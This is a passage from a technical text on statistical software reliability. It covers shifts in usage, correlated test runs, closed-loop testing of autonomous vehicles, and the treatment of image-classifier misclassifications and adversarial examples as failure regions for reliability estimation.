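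Miller and colleagues had suggested discarding old tests until the rest matched the new usage. Bishop and Povyakalo's result justifies this, but in the example only 59 of the 3,000 tests remain relevant under the new usage. Bishop and Povyakalo also criticise a formula that Wolfgang Ehrenberger published in 2013, which adds up p(j)²/n(j) over the strata and multiplies the sum by 3. For the same example, the formula gives about 0.006 (they print 0.002), far below the exact limit of 0.040.

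The method allows for changes in the shares of the strata but not for changes within them. If transients become more violent as well as more frequent, the old transient tests no longer represent them. Bishop and Povyakalo also offer a version that uses code segments in place of strata. In the example with two branches, it multiplies the limit by 50 instead of 17.2 because it uses the worst segment rather than the average. This version still assumes that failures are proportional to executions, so it would not work for the mistyped constant either. Their later paper, *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (2020), derives a limit for a whole system from failure-free tests of its components.

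Self-driving cars have revived the problem, because roads, traffic and weather keep changing. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) defines a car's failure probability per driving scenario in the same way as Nelson's P. It lists changes in the usage distribution among the problems that still need work.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, offer a partial answer for a car that has driven through the winter without failure and will now be driven in summer. Their Bayesian calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with a few stated beliefs. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the assessor can be 84.4 per cent confident that the failure probability is at most 0.001. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this confidence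 to about 90 per cent, as would roughly 120 more failure-free summer scenarios.

Most of that confidence comes from the assessor's starting beliefs. The assessor begins 80 per cent sure that the failure probability is no more than 0.0001 in each season, and 90 per cent sure that summer is no worse than winter. The second belief is based on adverse conditions making up 9 per cent of summer scenarios and 14 per cent of winter ones. This supports the belief only if the car's failures occur in adverse conditions. If its cameras cope with rain but not with low sun, summer could be worse.

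## When each input resembles the one before

Nelson's product formula, (1 − P)^n, assumes that each run's input is drawn independently. A controller that reads its sensors ten times a second violates this assumption, because temperatures and pressures barely change in a tenth of a second. If one reading falls in a failure region, the next probably will too, and a reading outside the region will probably be followed by another outside it.

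Suppose the original trip program monitors a plant in which x stays at 0.5 while y climbs from 0.4 to 0.7 by 0.001 per run, then drops back and climbs again. On each climb the program is right for 100 runs, wrong for the 100 runs in which x + y is between 1 and 1.1, and right for the last 100. P is one third. Every climb therefore includes 100 successes in a row, although the product formula gives that a probability of about 2.5 in a billion billion.

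### Bishop's random walks

Bishop describes two sets of tests on the reactor-trip programs whose failure regions he later plotted in slices. The first used independent, uniformly random inputs. The times the programs ran without failing fitted a constant failure rate, as Nelson's model predicts, but the lengths of the failing spells fitted a constant rate for only about half the faults. The other faults corrupted variables that the program kept from one run to the next, so one failure affected the chance of another even though the inputs were independent.

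The second set imitated a real plant with a random walk, in which every input moved by a small random step on each run. The mean failure rate was very similar, but the program now became less likely to fail the longer it had survived. The probability of surviving exactly n runs followed a power law, A/n^k, where A is a constant and k was between 1.2 and 1.8, depending on the fault. The chance of failing on the next run is then roughly (k − 1)/n, which for k = 1.5 is 5 per cent after 10 successful runs and 0.05 per cent after 1,000.

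Contiguous failure regions explain the result. Just after a run of failures, the input is still beside the region and can easily move back in. The longer it stays out, the farther away it has probably moved. Coin-tossing theory gives k = 1.5 for the time a gambler's winnings take to return to zero, which is the same problem in one dimension.

The chance of failure cannot keep falling, because the inputs have a limited range. After n steps of average size s, a random walk has moved about s√n from its starting point, so it takes about (r/s)² steps to cover a range r. If each step averages 10 per cent of the range, that takes about 100 runs. Bishop's experiments confirmed that the chance of failure settled after about that many runs, at a level well below the mean failure rate.

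### Step size and surface area

The mean failure rate is the share of runs that fail. If successful spells last t(S) runs on average and failing spells last t(F), then

P = t(F)/(t(S) + t(F)).

In each cycle, the input moves a distance d outside the failure region and then a distance w inside it. With steps of size s, these distances take d/s and w/s runs. Smaller steps therefore lengthen the spells of both success and failure, but s cancels out of the formula for P, leaving w/(d + w). In the trip example, d is 0.2 and w is 0.1. Steps of 0.001 give 200 successes followed by 100 failures, and steps of 0.002 give 100 followed by 50, so P is one third in both cases.

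The surface area of the region matters because an input that moves in small steps has to enter through the surface. After a long successful spell, the next run can fail only if the current input is within one step of the region. Such inputs form a thin layer around the region with a volume of about A × s, where A is now the surface area. Few surviving inputs are in this layer, because inputs that come this close tend to enter the region. In Bishop's simulations, the density of surviving inputs there was roughly proportional to s. The chance of failure on the next run is therefore roughly proportional to A × s², and the mean further survival time to 1/(A × s²), neither of which includes the region's volume.

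Bishop checked this by simulating failure regions of equal volume but different shapes, and found that mean survival times could differ by a factor of ten. For example, suppose the input domain is a cube with sides 1 unit long. A slab that crosses the domain and fills 0.3 per cent of it has two faces with a total area of 2, while a small cube of the same volume has a surface area of 0.125. Both give a failure probability of 0.003 under uniform usage, but slowly changing inputs enter the slab more often and leave it sooner.

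In another simulation, the failure region filled 10 per cent of the input domain and no step exceeded 3 per cent of the range. If the inputs had been drawn independently, the program would have averaged 9 successes before the next failure, whatever had happened before. Bishop reports that it instead survived a mean of over 100 runs from the start of a successful spell. Once it had survived 100 runs, the mean number of further runs was more than 1,000, and this rose to over 5,000 in the long run.

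These figures look too high for steps of that size. For one-dimensional steps spread evenly up to 3 per cent in either direction, random-walk theory gives about 60 runs at the start and 570 in the long run. A maximum step of 1 per cent would give about 180 and 5,000, which fits the reported figures better. Even 60 and 570 are far above 9.

### Bursts, restarts and faster tests

Failures in a slowly changing environment come in bursts separated by long quiet periods. Restarting the program during a burst helps little if the plant is still in the same condition, so an outage can last much longer than the operators expect. Bishop also notes that quiet periods shorten when conditions change quickly. An aircraft's software may run for a long time in level flight, then fail when the pilot aborts a landing.

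A long run without failures is therefore weak evidence of how the program will perform after a sudden change in its inputs. By the relation above, tripling the step size cuts the long-run survival time to about a ninth. A long run without failures can even mean that a failure is near. In the trip example, where y climbs steadily, a program that has just completed 190 successful runs is ten runs away from its next failure.

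Bishop suggests that testers could use the effect by making inputs change faster than they do in normal operation. If the program survives an average of 1,000 runs with steps ten times the normal size, they would predict an average of 10,000 runs in normal operation. He has in mind systems such as an unstable aircraft, where a few failed runs are fatal and the length of the burst hardly matters.

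The method works only while the steps are smaller than the width of the failure region. Larger steps can jump over the region, and the width of an undiscovered region is unknown. If normal steps are already larger than that width, increasing them does not speed up the test, and multiplying the result by ten overstates the survival time tenfold. For wider regions and random-walk inputs, the method underestimates survival time, which is the safer error, because long-run survival grows with the square of the scaling factor. Large jumps may also trigger a program's checks for faulty sensors, so that the test exercises different code.

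### How many tests a correlated record is worth

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a simple model of dependence between runs. It adds one number to the failure probability P: the probability c that a failure follows a failure. For P to stay the same from run to run, a failure must follow a success with probability (1 − c)P/(1 − P). The program then passes n tests with probability

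(1 − P) × [1 − (1 − c)P/(1 − P)]^(n − 1).

If c equals P, the runs are independent and this reduces to (1 − P)^n. If c is 0.9, failures come in bursts that last ten runs on average. The table compares the two cases for a program with a failure probability of 0.001.

| | Independent runs | Bursts averaging ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing 2,995 tests | 5% | 74% |
| Chance of completing 1,000 runs in use without a failure | 37% | 90% |
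| Chance that a burst lasts more than five runs | About 10⁻¹⁵ | 59% |

The first row shows why correlated tests are dangerous. If the runs were independent, 2,995 passes would rule out this program at 95 per cent confidence, but with correlated runs the program has a good chance of passing them all. The testers would need about 30,000 passes, ten times as many, to reach the same confidence.

Nobody knows c for a program that has never failed, so Salako and Zhao calculate the lowest confidence consistent with an assessor's stated doubts. In one example, the assessor wants P to be at most 0.0001 and gives a 5 per cent probability to positive correlation between tests. As passes accumulate, this confidence rises to a maximum and then falls towards zero. It falls because a bad program whose results are perfectly correlated passes any number of tests with probability 1 − P, while a good program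 with independent runs and a small but non-zero P becomes slightly less likely to pass them all with each added test.

This is a worst case, and it depends on the assessor ruling out a program with no faults. Salako and Zhao's preliminary results suggest that the problem is much less severe if the assessor gives some probability to P being exactly zero. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, a 2022 companion paper, notes that safety-critical software usually has to complete many runs without failing, and that an assessor might ask whether those successes were correlated.

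### Choosing what counts as a run

In the table's second row, correlation makes the product formula underestimate the chance of completing 1,000 runs. Littlewood and Strigini warn that correlation in testing makes the estimated failure probability too optimistic, while correlation in use makes predictions of survival too pessimistic. If both are present, the prediction can be too optimistic or too pessimistic. They recommend making each run long enough that successive runs in use are independent.

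A control program runs in cycles, and in each cycle it reads its sensors once and calculates its outputs. Because cycles are seldom independent, the alternative to treating each cycle's readings as an input is to treat a whole trajectory, the sequence of readings over many cycles, as one input. If a program reads two measurements in each of 100 cycles, that input consists of 200 numbers. For the trip program, the natural trajectory is one climb from normal operation to the point where the program trips. The program takes ten readings a second and trips ten seconds late on every climb. Its failure probability is one third per cycle, but 1 per demand if the plant cannot tolerate the delay.

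For software that operates for a limited time, such as a spacecraft's launch controller, Littlewood and Strigini suggest treating the whole mission as one run. If missions are too long to test enough of them, testers can divide them into phases, provided the phases are independent. They can also look for points where the program starts afresh. A reset counts only if the inputs after it do not depend on those before it.

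Some software, such as the controller of a satellite in orbit, runs for years without a natural end. Testers can then count bursts of failures instead of failed cycles. If bursts are short and far apart, their starting times are close to independent, and the usual methods for estimating a constant failure rate apply. Testers should still run more than a few sequences, because if some missions are much more failure-prone than others for unknown reasons, a handful of long sequences may all represent the safer missions.

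The right unit also depends on the consequences of a failure. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a spacecraft that loses one photograph for every failed cycle. Its owner needs the average failure rate per cycle. If the first failed cycle destroys the craft, the owner needs the time to the first burst. If the craft can survive a short burst, both the frequency and the length of bursts matter.

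Many controlled systems are of the last kind. For this reason, Bondavalli, Chiaradonna and colleagues, in *A Contribution to Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant, Iterative-Execution Software*, argue that system failure must be defined over successive cycles. Chiaradonna and Di Giandomenico (1994), in *Modelling correlation among successive imputs in software dependability analyses*, likewise allow for repeated failures that are harmless individually but together end a mission. As the table's third row shows, independent failures almost never harm a plant that tolerates five wrong outputs in a row but not six, while more than half of the correlated bursts do.

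### When outputs affect later inputs

A controller's outputs move the vehicle or change the plant, so they affect what it reads next. In *Statistical Modelling of Software Reliability*, Miller (1993) discusses this feedback for a NASA experiment with the guidance software of a fictitious planetary lander. The software runs for about 2,000 cycles per descent. An error can push the lander off course, and the software then receives inputs that a correct program would never receive.

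Nelson's formula treats the usage probabilities p(i) as separate from the failure markers y(i), but for a single cycle of the lander's software, the program's errors change p(i). Repairing one fault can also change which other faults the program encounters later in the descent. Dividing the descent into phases doesn't fully solve the problem, because two programs that both meet the specification can begin the second phase in different states.

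Miller therefore recommends simulating whole missions. Testers draw the lander's initial position and speed, the wind and the planet's physical properties at random, and let the program fly the descent. These dozen or so numbers are the input, and their distribution doesn't depend on the program. Testers must still define a successful mission. In the experiment, any departure from the specification counted as a failure, although Miller notes that a well-designed lander should be able to land safely despite one bad cycle.

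Recent work on self-driving cars shows how misleading results from separate cycles can be. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) distinguishes open-loop tests, which score a driving model in situations that a human driver reached, from closed-loop tests, in which the model's own decisions determine what it encounters. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on turns at junctions. Four models planned 86 to 95 per cent of turns successfully in open-loop tests but completed only 9 to 68 per cent in closed-loop simulators, even though the closed-loop scoring rule was more lenient.

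Those two sets of turns came from different scenes, but Gao and colleagues also made a closer comparison. Inside junctions, one model's plan strayed more than a metre from the human driver's path on 2 to 3 per cent of frames when it started from recorded positions, and on 12 per cent when the model drove itself. Small errors in direction were often responsible. Correcting each plan for the car's heading error, typically less than two degrees, fixed 36 of 71 failed turns, whereas rotating plans by the same angles in random directions fixed only three.

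Open-loop tests are still useful for comparing models. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.90 between open-loop and closed-loop scores. But even when open-loop tests rank models well, they don't give a failure probability or reliably show that an update is an improvement. In *ContinualDrive* (2026), one planner's open-loop error improved after 6 of 12 series of updates, but its results on all four closed-loop measures got worse after all 12.

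### Estimating failure over whole sequences

Random disturbances during a mission, such as sensor noise or gusts of wind, are part of the input too. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) defines the failure probability as the total probability of all trajectories that end in failure. This is Nelson's P with a complete trajectory as the input. For a simulated F-16 system that prevents crashes into the ground, each trajectory includes six disturbances at each of 200 time steps, or 1,200 numbers.

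Their method learns which disturbances are likely to cause a failure from each state, and draws those more often. It then weights each failing trajectory by its density ratio, the same correction that testers use to reweight a log. Because the disturbances arrive one at a time, the weight is a product over the time steps,

w = [d(1)/q(1)] × [d(2)/q(2)] × … × [d(T)/q(T)],

where d(t) is the probability density of the disturbance at step t in actual use, given the current state, and q(t) is its density in the test.

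Delecki and colleagues tried this on four simulated systems with failure probabilities of about 2 to 7 in 100,000 trajectories. With 50,000 trajectories per estimate, the average error was between 6 and 18 per cent of the true value, compared with 28 to 81 per cent for ordinary random sampling. But the test distribution has to cover every way of failing. On a pendulum that could fall to the left or right, an older method concentrated on one side and underestimated the failure probability by about half. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes a related estimator with guaranteed error limits for a finite number of samples.

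In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) searched for failures in a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. Their simulations added noise to the truck's estimate of another vehicle's position while that vehicle cut in ahead of it. The truck had no collisions in 2,000 ordinary random episodes, which supports an upper limit of about 0.0015 per episode at 95 per cent confidence. Two search methods, run for 300 episodes each, caused collisions in 94.6 and 3.1 per cent of episodes. These methods selected noise to cause collisions, and the percentages are not corrected for that selection, so neither is a failure probability. The limit of 0.0015 applies only to the simulated noise, which the team based on the largest errors a sensor specification would allow rather than on measurements from a real truck.

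## Misclassified inputs of a neural network as failure regions

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. If it handles separate pictures, it avoids most of the trouble with dependent runs, because it stores nothing between them and its answer doesn't affect which picture comes next. Nelson's model then applies directly. People who build classifiers routinely publish test accuracy, the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly, and one minus that accuracy is Nelson's estimate, f/n.

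### The same model in other words

| Input-domain model | Image classifier |
|---|---|
| Input | A picture, stored as a list of brightness values |
| Oracle | The true label, usually a person's judgement |
| Failure set | All pictures for which the network's label differs from the true one |
| Test distribution | The process that produced the test pictures |
| Nelson's estimate, f/n | One minus test accuracy |
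| Failure region | A group of misclassified pictures that lie together or share a description |
| Repair | Retraining |

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an accuracy of 94.85 per cent for a standard network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The test set has 10,000 photographs, so the network misclassified 515. The estimated failure probability is therefore 0.0515, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.047 to 0.056.

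That interval covers only the sampling error from drawing those 10,000 photographs. Each class makes up a tenth of the test set, which would rarely be true in use. If the network is worse at classifying cats than trucks and a buyer's pictures are mostly of cats, the buyer has to weight each class's failure rate by its share of usage, as with any other strata.

### What does not carry over

In the three-line trip program, an analyst could trace every missed trip to line 1. A neural network has no such line, because its behaviour comes from millions of numerical weights that a training algorithm adjusted to fit a set of labelled examples, and most of the weights contribute to each answer. The code can carry out the intended arithmetic correctly and still classify a dog as a cat. Because there is no fault to define a failure region, the region can only be a group of errors that someone has a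 reason to group together.

The oracle is also weaker, because no formula determines which pictures show a dog. People label the test set, and they make mistakes and disagree about unclear pictures. If 1 per cent of the labels are wrong, this hardly matters when the true failure probability is 0.05, but the test cannot support a figure of 0.001.

Labelling is harder still when researchers alter pictures by the thousand, because nobody looks at each result. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, distinguish three definitions of an error on an altered picture. The first compares the network's answer with its own answer on the original, the second with the true label of the original, and the third with the true label of the altered picture. Only the third matches Nelson's failure set. The three definitions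 nearly coincide if the network is accurate and the alteration is too small to change what the picture shows.

Many possible inputs have no true label. Most lists of brightness values look like television static, but a network with only ten classes still assigns one of them. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random static and adjusted it until a standard network assigned more than 90 per cent confidence to a class such as "cat". To a person it still looked like static. They did the same with CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. The resulting static scored twice as high against a string of gibberish as real photographs usually score against their descriptions.

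For inputs such as images of static, the marker y(i) is undefined until someone decides what the network should do. An engineer might exclude static from the input domain, or require the network to answer "none of these" and count any other label as a failure. This choice barely affects the failure probability if static reaches the network only when a camera breaks, but it would determine the result if every possible picture were equally likely.

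Retraining is a cruder repair than editing a line of code, because it can move every failure region at once. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, studied adversarial training, which trains a network on pictures deliberately altered to cause errors. On CIFAR-10, it improved accuracy on noisy and blurred pictures, but on pictures with severely reduced contrast, accuracy fell from 85.7 to 55.3 per cent. A test set that covers only the errors the retraining was meant to remove would not reveal such a loss.

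### How close the nearest error is

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, on purpose, so that a network misclassifies it. The change is often too small for a person to see. Ford and colleagues argue that such examples are about what one should expect from the network's error rate in random noise, even if the network is right on 95 per cent of ordinary pictures and copes with a fair amount of noise.

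Suppose a picture consists of n brightness values between 0 and 1, and random noise adds to each an independent, normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ. Suppose also that the boundary of the failure set is flat, like a wall at a distance d from the picture. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the wall can carry the picture across it. That part is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, however many other directions there are. The share of noisy copies that the network misclassifies is therefore

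μ = 1 − Φ(d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Solving for the distance gives

d = σΦ⁻¹(1 − μ).

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1 per cent, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, and the nearest error is 0.23 from the picture.

A typical noisy copy is much farther away. Its squared distance from the original is the sum of n squared changes, each averaging σ², so the distance is about σ√n. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a typical noisy copy is 38.8 away, 167 times as far as the nearest error. A change of length 0.23 spread evenly over the picture would alter each value by only 0.0006. With only three values, a typical noisy copy would be 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error.

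The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about normal distributions, removes the need to assume that the boundary is flat. Of all the sets that contain 1 per cent of the noisy copies, the other copies are farthest from one with a flat boundary. So at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, for any network and any shape of failure set.

But the theorem applies to the distance from the noisy copies to the nearest error and does not limit the distance from the original picture. A network that failed on exactly those pictures more than 38.96 from the original would misclassify about 1 per cent of the noisy copies. Most of the other copies would be close to an error, but the original would be almost 39 away from one.

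The claim about original pictures therefore rests on experiments. For each test picture, Ford and colleagues found the noise level that produced a 1 per cent error rate, then used a search algorithm to look for the nearest error. For most pictures, the distance to the error it found was close to the flat-boundary prediction. On a photograph of a panda, the formula predicted an error with the label "miniature poodle" at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. When any wrong label counted, the search found an error at 0.024.

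They also plotted slices through three points: the original picture, an error found with random noise, and an error found by the search. Testers make similar plots for ordinary programs. In the slices they describe, both errors belonged to the same region, whose edge looked nearly straight. An adversarially trained network for handwritten digits was one exception. The training made it more resistant to small changes but no better at handling noise, so its boundary cannot have been close to flat.

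### Two spheres and what they left open

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, had already studied an artificial problem with a known answer. A network had to classify points in 500 dimensions by which of two concentric spheres they lay on, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. After training on 50 million points, it made no errors on 20 million random test points, so its failure probability was at most 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ at 95 per cent confidence.

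A search that moved points along the spheres still found errors. On the inner sphere, a random point was on average 0.18 from the nearest error, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. A randomly drawn input almost never fell in the failure set, but nearly every input was close to it. When Gilmer and colleagues repeated the training in fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors.

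They proved that this closeness follows from the geometry. If a network misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n. In 500 dimensions, the limit is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1 per cent. Doubling it would require an error rate of about one in 600,000. The networks they measured differed greatly in design but came close to this limit.

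Adversarial examples are avoidable on the spheres, although some readers took such results to mean that they are not. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network whose boundary is always an ellipsoid, and with 50 million training points it had no errors. With one million, it passed 20 million random tests even though more than 300 of its 500 coefficients were outside the correct range. When they started it from a perfect setting and continued training, errors reappeared within 1,000 steps while the average score kept improving. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that should classify the spheres almost perfectly, even under attack, after a modest amount of training.

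Real pictures are also less constrained than points on a sphere. For a standard set of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical failure set that contained 1 per cent of the digits and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from the rest. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent, the average distance to a failure was only 1.3. Networks could therefore become much harder to attack without becoming more accurate.

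Later work confirmed that the number of dimensions matters but weakened the claim that it explains everything. Proofs that adversarial examples must exist assume that each class of pictures spreads fairly smoothly over the space of possible pictures. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real classes occupy a tiny part of that space, and an even smaller part at higher resolutions. When they put their measurements into one such theorem, its lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example was negative, so it guaranteed nothing. Their volume estimates are rough because they had to enlarge their dataset with flipped, cropped and otherwise altered pictures.

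They then attacked 192 networks trained on three collections of pictures at several resolutions. When the resolution rose from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, the mean squared change per value needed to fool the most robust network on 90 per cent of pictures fell by a factor of about 6 for food photographs and more than 20 for AI-generated pictures, which made the change harder to see. But the larger pictures have 39 times as many values, so the total distance rose from about 2.0 to 5.2 for the food photographs and from 0.9 to 1.2 for the AI-generated pictures. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise treats the sphere theorem as a warning about geometry that probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

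Salvatore and colleagues propose that a network's vulnerability to attack depends on the size of the region it assigns to each class. They estimate that the inputs a standard network confidently classifies as cats vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photographs of cats vary in about 10 to 20. A region that large comes close to every picture. Across 18 networks, those with smaller regions withstood attacks better, although even the best had regions of about 250 dimensions.

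The correlation is suggestive, but part of it may come from how they sampled. Each sample began as random static and was changed only until the network became confident. If the region where the network is confident is close by, most of the original static remains, and static varies in every dimension. A high dimension count may therefore partly reflect how close the region was. They acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on why adversarial examples exist.

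### One network, many accuracies

A change in usage can alter a network's failure rate more than most retraining does. Zhang and colleagues took the photographs that their standard CIFAR-10 network had classified correctly and changed each brightness value by a random amount. The network was still right 97.6 per cent of the time with changes of up to 0.03, but only 47.1 per cent with changes of up to 0.12. When they drew the changes from a normal distribution at the 0.12 setting, the figure fell to 30.6 per cent.

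Ford and colleagues tested a larger network on artificially damaged photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. They then tested a version of the network trained on noisy pictures.

| Damage to the picture | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, trained with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 40.3% | 67.5% |
| Blur, as through frosted glass | 26.4% | 39.4% |
| Changed brightness | 68.6% | 68.8% |
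| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Changed contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% |

Neither version is better on every kind of picture, so the choice depends on usage. If all pictures are either foggy or noisy, the noise-trained version is more reliable unless more than 82 per cent are foggy. Artificial fog only approximates real fog, so these figures show what the network is sensitive to but not how often it would fail on a foggy day.

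Some changes in usage that affect accuracy are hard to notice. On pictures with the heaviest noise, the noise-trained network was 57 per cent accurate when the program added the noise just before the test, but only 10 per cent accurate when the noise had been added in advance and the pictures saved as JPEG files, a compressed format. An operator who changed the file format to save disk space would probably not think of it as a change in usage.

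### Finding groups of errors that people can describe

Testers chose the fog and blur groups before they looked at any results, but analysts can also start from the errors. They cluster the test pictures by the numbers that the network computes in one of its late layers, which tend to be similar for pictures with similar content. Clustering by raw brightness values works less well, because two photographs of the same cat can differ in almost every value. The analysts then look for a description that fits the pictures in each cluster with a high error rate, such as "white cats on snow". A language model can suggest descriptions.

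The description is useful because it also covers pictures outside the cluster. An operator can estimate how often white cats on snow will occur in use, collect more pictures of them and avoid relying on the network when they appear.

A group of inputs with many errors may be a coincidence. Suppose a network misclassifies 5.15 per cent of its test pictures and an analyst examines groups of 40. If the errors were scattered at random, a group would have about a 1.6 per cent chance of containing six or more. Among 1,000 groups, about 16 would have this many by chance, and the analyst could probably find a description to fit each one. The analyst therefore needs to collect new pictures that fit the description and measure the error rate on those. Even a group whose error rate really is high may add little to the failure probability. If it makes up 0.4 per cent of usage and fails 15 per cent of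 the time, it contributes 0.0006.

### Any nearby error, or the share of usage that fails

Researchers disagree about whether to judge a classifier by the existence of errors near its inputs or by how often they occur. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, calls the first criterion adversarial robustness and the second probabilistic robustness. A network is adversarially robust on a picture if no alteration within a given distance changes its answer. Its probabilistic robustness is the probability that a random alteration within that distance leaves the answer unchanged.

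Zhao argues that adversarial robustness matters for security, but that in ordinary use it is enough to keep the risk of an error below an acceptable level. This second standard, probabilistic robustness, can also be more practical. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that for some classes of problem, it loses almost no accuracy and needs no extra training data, whereas guarding against every possible alteration can reduce accuracy and require far more data.

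Both measures can be written as failure probabilities. An attacker who can move each input by up to ε causes a failure whenever an error lies within that distance, so the adversarial failure probability is the usage share of the failure set enlarged by ε in every direction. In the trip program under uniform usage, an attacker who can move the readings by up to 0.01 raises the failure probability from 0.095 to 0.122. In the noise example with 150,528 values, errors make up 1 per cent of the noisy copies, but by the isoperimetric inequality, the failure set enlarged by 0.47 contains at least 99 per cent of them. The two measures are therefore close for a program with two inputs but can be almost unrelated for a picture.

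Results from Zhang and colleagues show how much the choice matters. The table compares their standard network with an adversarially trained one. They report results under noise only for pictures that each network classified correctly without noise, so multiplying these results by the network's accuracy on unaltered pictures gives the share of all test pictures that it labels correctly both with and without noise.

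| CIFAR-10 test pictures | Standard network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94.9% | 83.8% |
| Random changes up to 0.03 | 92.6% | 83.5% |
| Random changes up to 0.08 | 72.3% | 82.1% |
| Random changes up to 0.12 | 44.6% | 79.5% |
| Strongest attack tested | 0% | 46.3% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", and they suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods to improve it. Their measure supports this, since at the smallest noise level the adversarially trained network keeps 99.6 per cent of its correct answers and the standard one keeps 97.6 per cent. But the standard network had more correct answers to begin with, so a user whose pictures contain little noise would see about twice as many failures after switching to the adversarially trained network.

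Definitions of probabilistic robustness also differ in how they treat errors on the original picture. Zhao's definition compares the network's answer on the altered picture with its answer on the original, so a network that gives every picture the same label scores 100 per cent. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) counts a failure whenever a wrong class scores at least as high as the right one. This version fits Nelson's model if the random alterations resemble those that occur in use. Uniform noise on every brightness value seldom resembles them, and a rotation or a dirty lens may be more realistic.

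None of these averages holds against an attacker who can choose the input freely. An attacker who knows one failing picture can send it every time, which puts all the probability on the failure set and makes the failure probability 1. The picture can be an ordinary photograph that the network misclassifies, with no invisible alteration. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that researchers who study a particular restriction on attackers for security purposes should give at least one realistic case where it would apply.

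Even an attacker with no search algorithm can exploit a modest error rate. If a network misclassifies 1 per cent of noisy copies of an input, an attacker who can keep submitting fresh copies has a 95 per cent chance of success within 299 attempts. Ford and colleagues conclude that a network that misclassifies inputs with random noise is already insecure.

Results from attacks are also harder to interpret than results from random sampling. A failed attack shows only that one algorithm found no error. A better algorithm might find one, so the measured accuracy under attack is an upper limit on the true value. Ford and colleagues examined several published defences that had seemed to work but had only made errors harder for the usual algorithms to find. None of them improved accuracy on inputs with random noise, so a simple noise test would have raised doubts about them.

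## Measuring how much usage falls on a network's misclassified inputs

Measuring test accuracy requires a label for every picture, usually from a person. Even if a network makes no errors on 10,000 labelled pictures, a tester can conclude, at 95 per cent confidence, only that its failure probability is below about 0.0003. A tester who wants to show that the probability is lower, or who has fewer labels, needs evidence beyond the test set.

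Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, get it by assuming that a label also holds for very similar inputs. They divide the input domain into small cells and estimate each cell's share of usage, u, and its misclassification rate, m. The failure probability is then

P ≈ u(1)m(1) + u(2)m(2) + … = Σ u(j)m(j).

This is stratified estimation with very small strata, except that most of the tests are random variations on labelled inputs, so nobody has to label each one.

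### The cell method on a square

The main example comes from a challenge set by Siemens Mobility, a rail technology company. A network classifies points in the unit square, which could stand for red and green traffic lights.

Each cell must be small enough to contain only one true label. Zhao and colleagues found that the closest two points with different labels were 0.004013 apart, so they used 62,500 cells with sides of 0.004. They cite evidence that images with different labels are also well separated in standard datasets. But the closest pair in a sample overstates the separation, because adding points can reduce the minimum distance but never increase it. In another, denser dataset, the distance was 0.002001, and they needed 250,000 cells. If the two classes touch, some cells will contain both labels no matter how small the cells are.

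They estimate usage with kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on each data point and averages the bumps. They then multiply the density at a cell's centre by the cell's area to get that cell's share of usage. The data points must come from actual use, but they don't need labels. In the example, the bumps are normal curves with a standard deviation of 0.2, so each one spreads over thousands of cells. The estimate therefore can't show sharp changes in usage, and bumps near the edge put part of their probability outside the square.

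The method estimates a cell's misclassification rate by drawing random inputs uniformly from the cell and counting how often the network's answer differs from the cell's label. If the labelled points in the cell share a label, that is the cell's label. If they have different labels, the rate is set to 1. If the cell contains no labelled points, its label is the one the network gives most often there.

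The table shows their results for three sets of points and two sets of pictures. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

| Data | Test error | Plain average over cells | Average weighted by usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | 0.0180 | 0.0030 | 0.0049 |
| Sparse points | 0.0800 | 0.0080 | 0.0083 |
| Dense points | 0.0079 | 0.0047 | 0.0052 |
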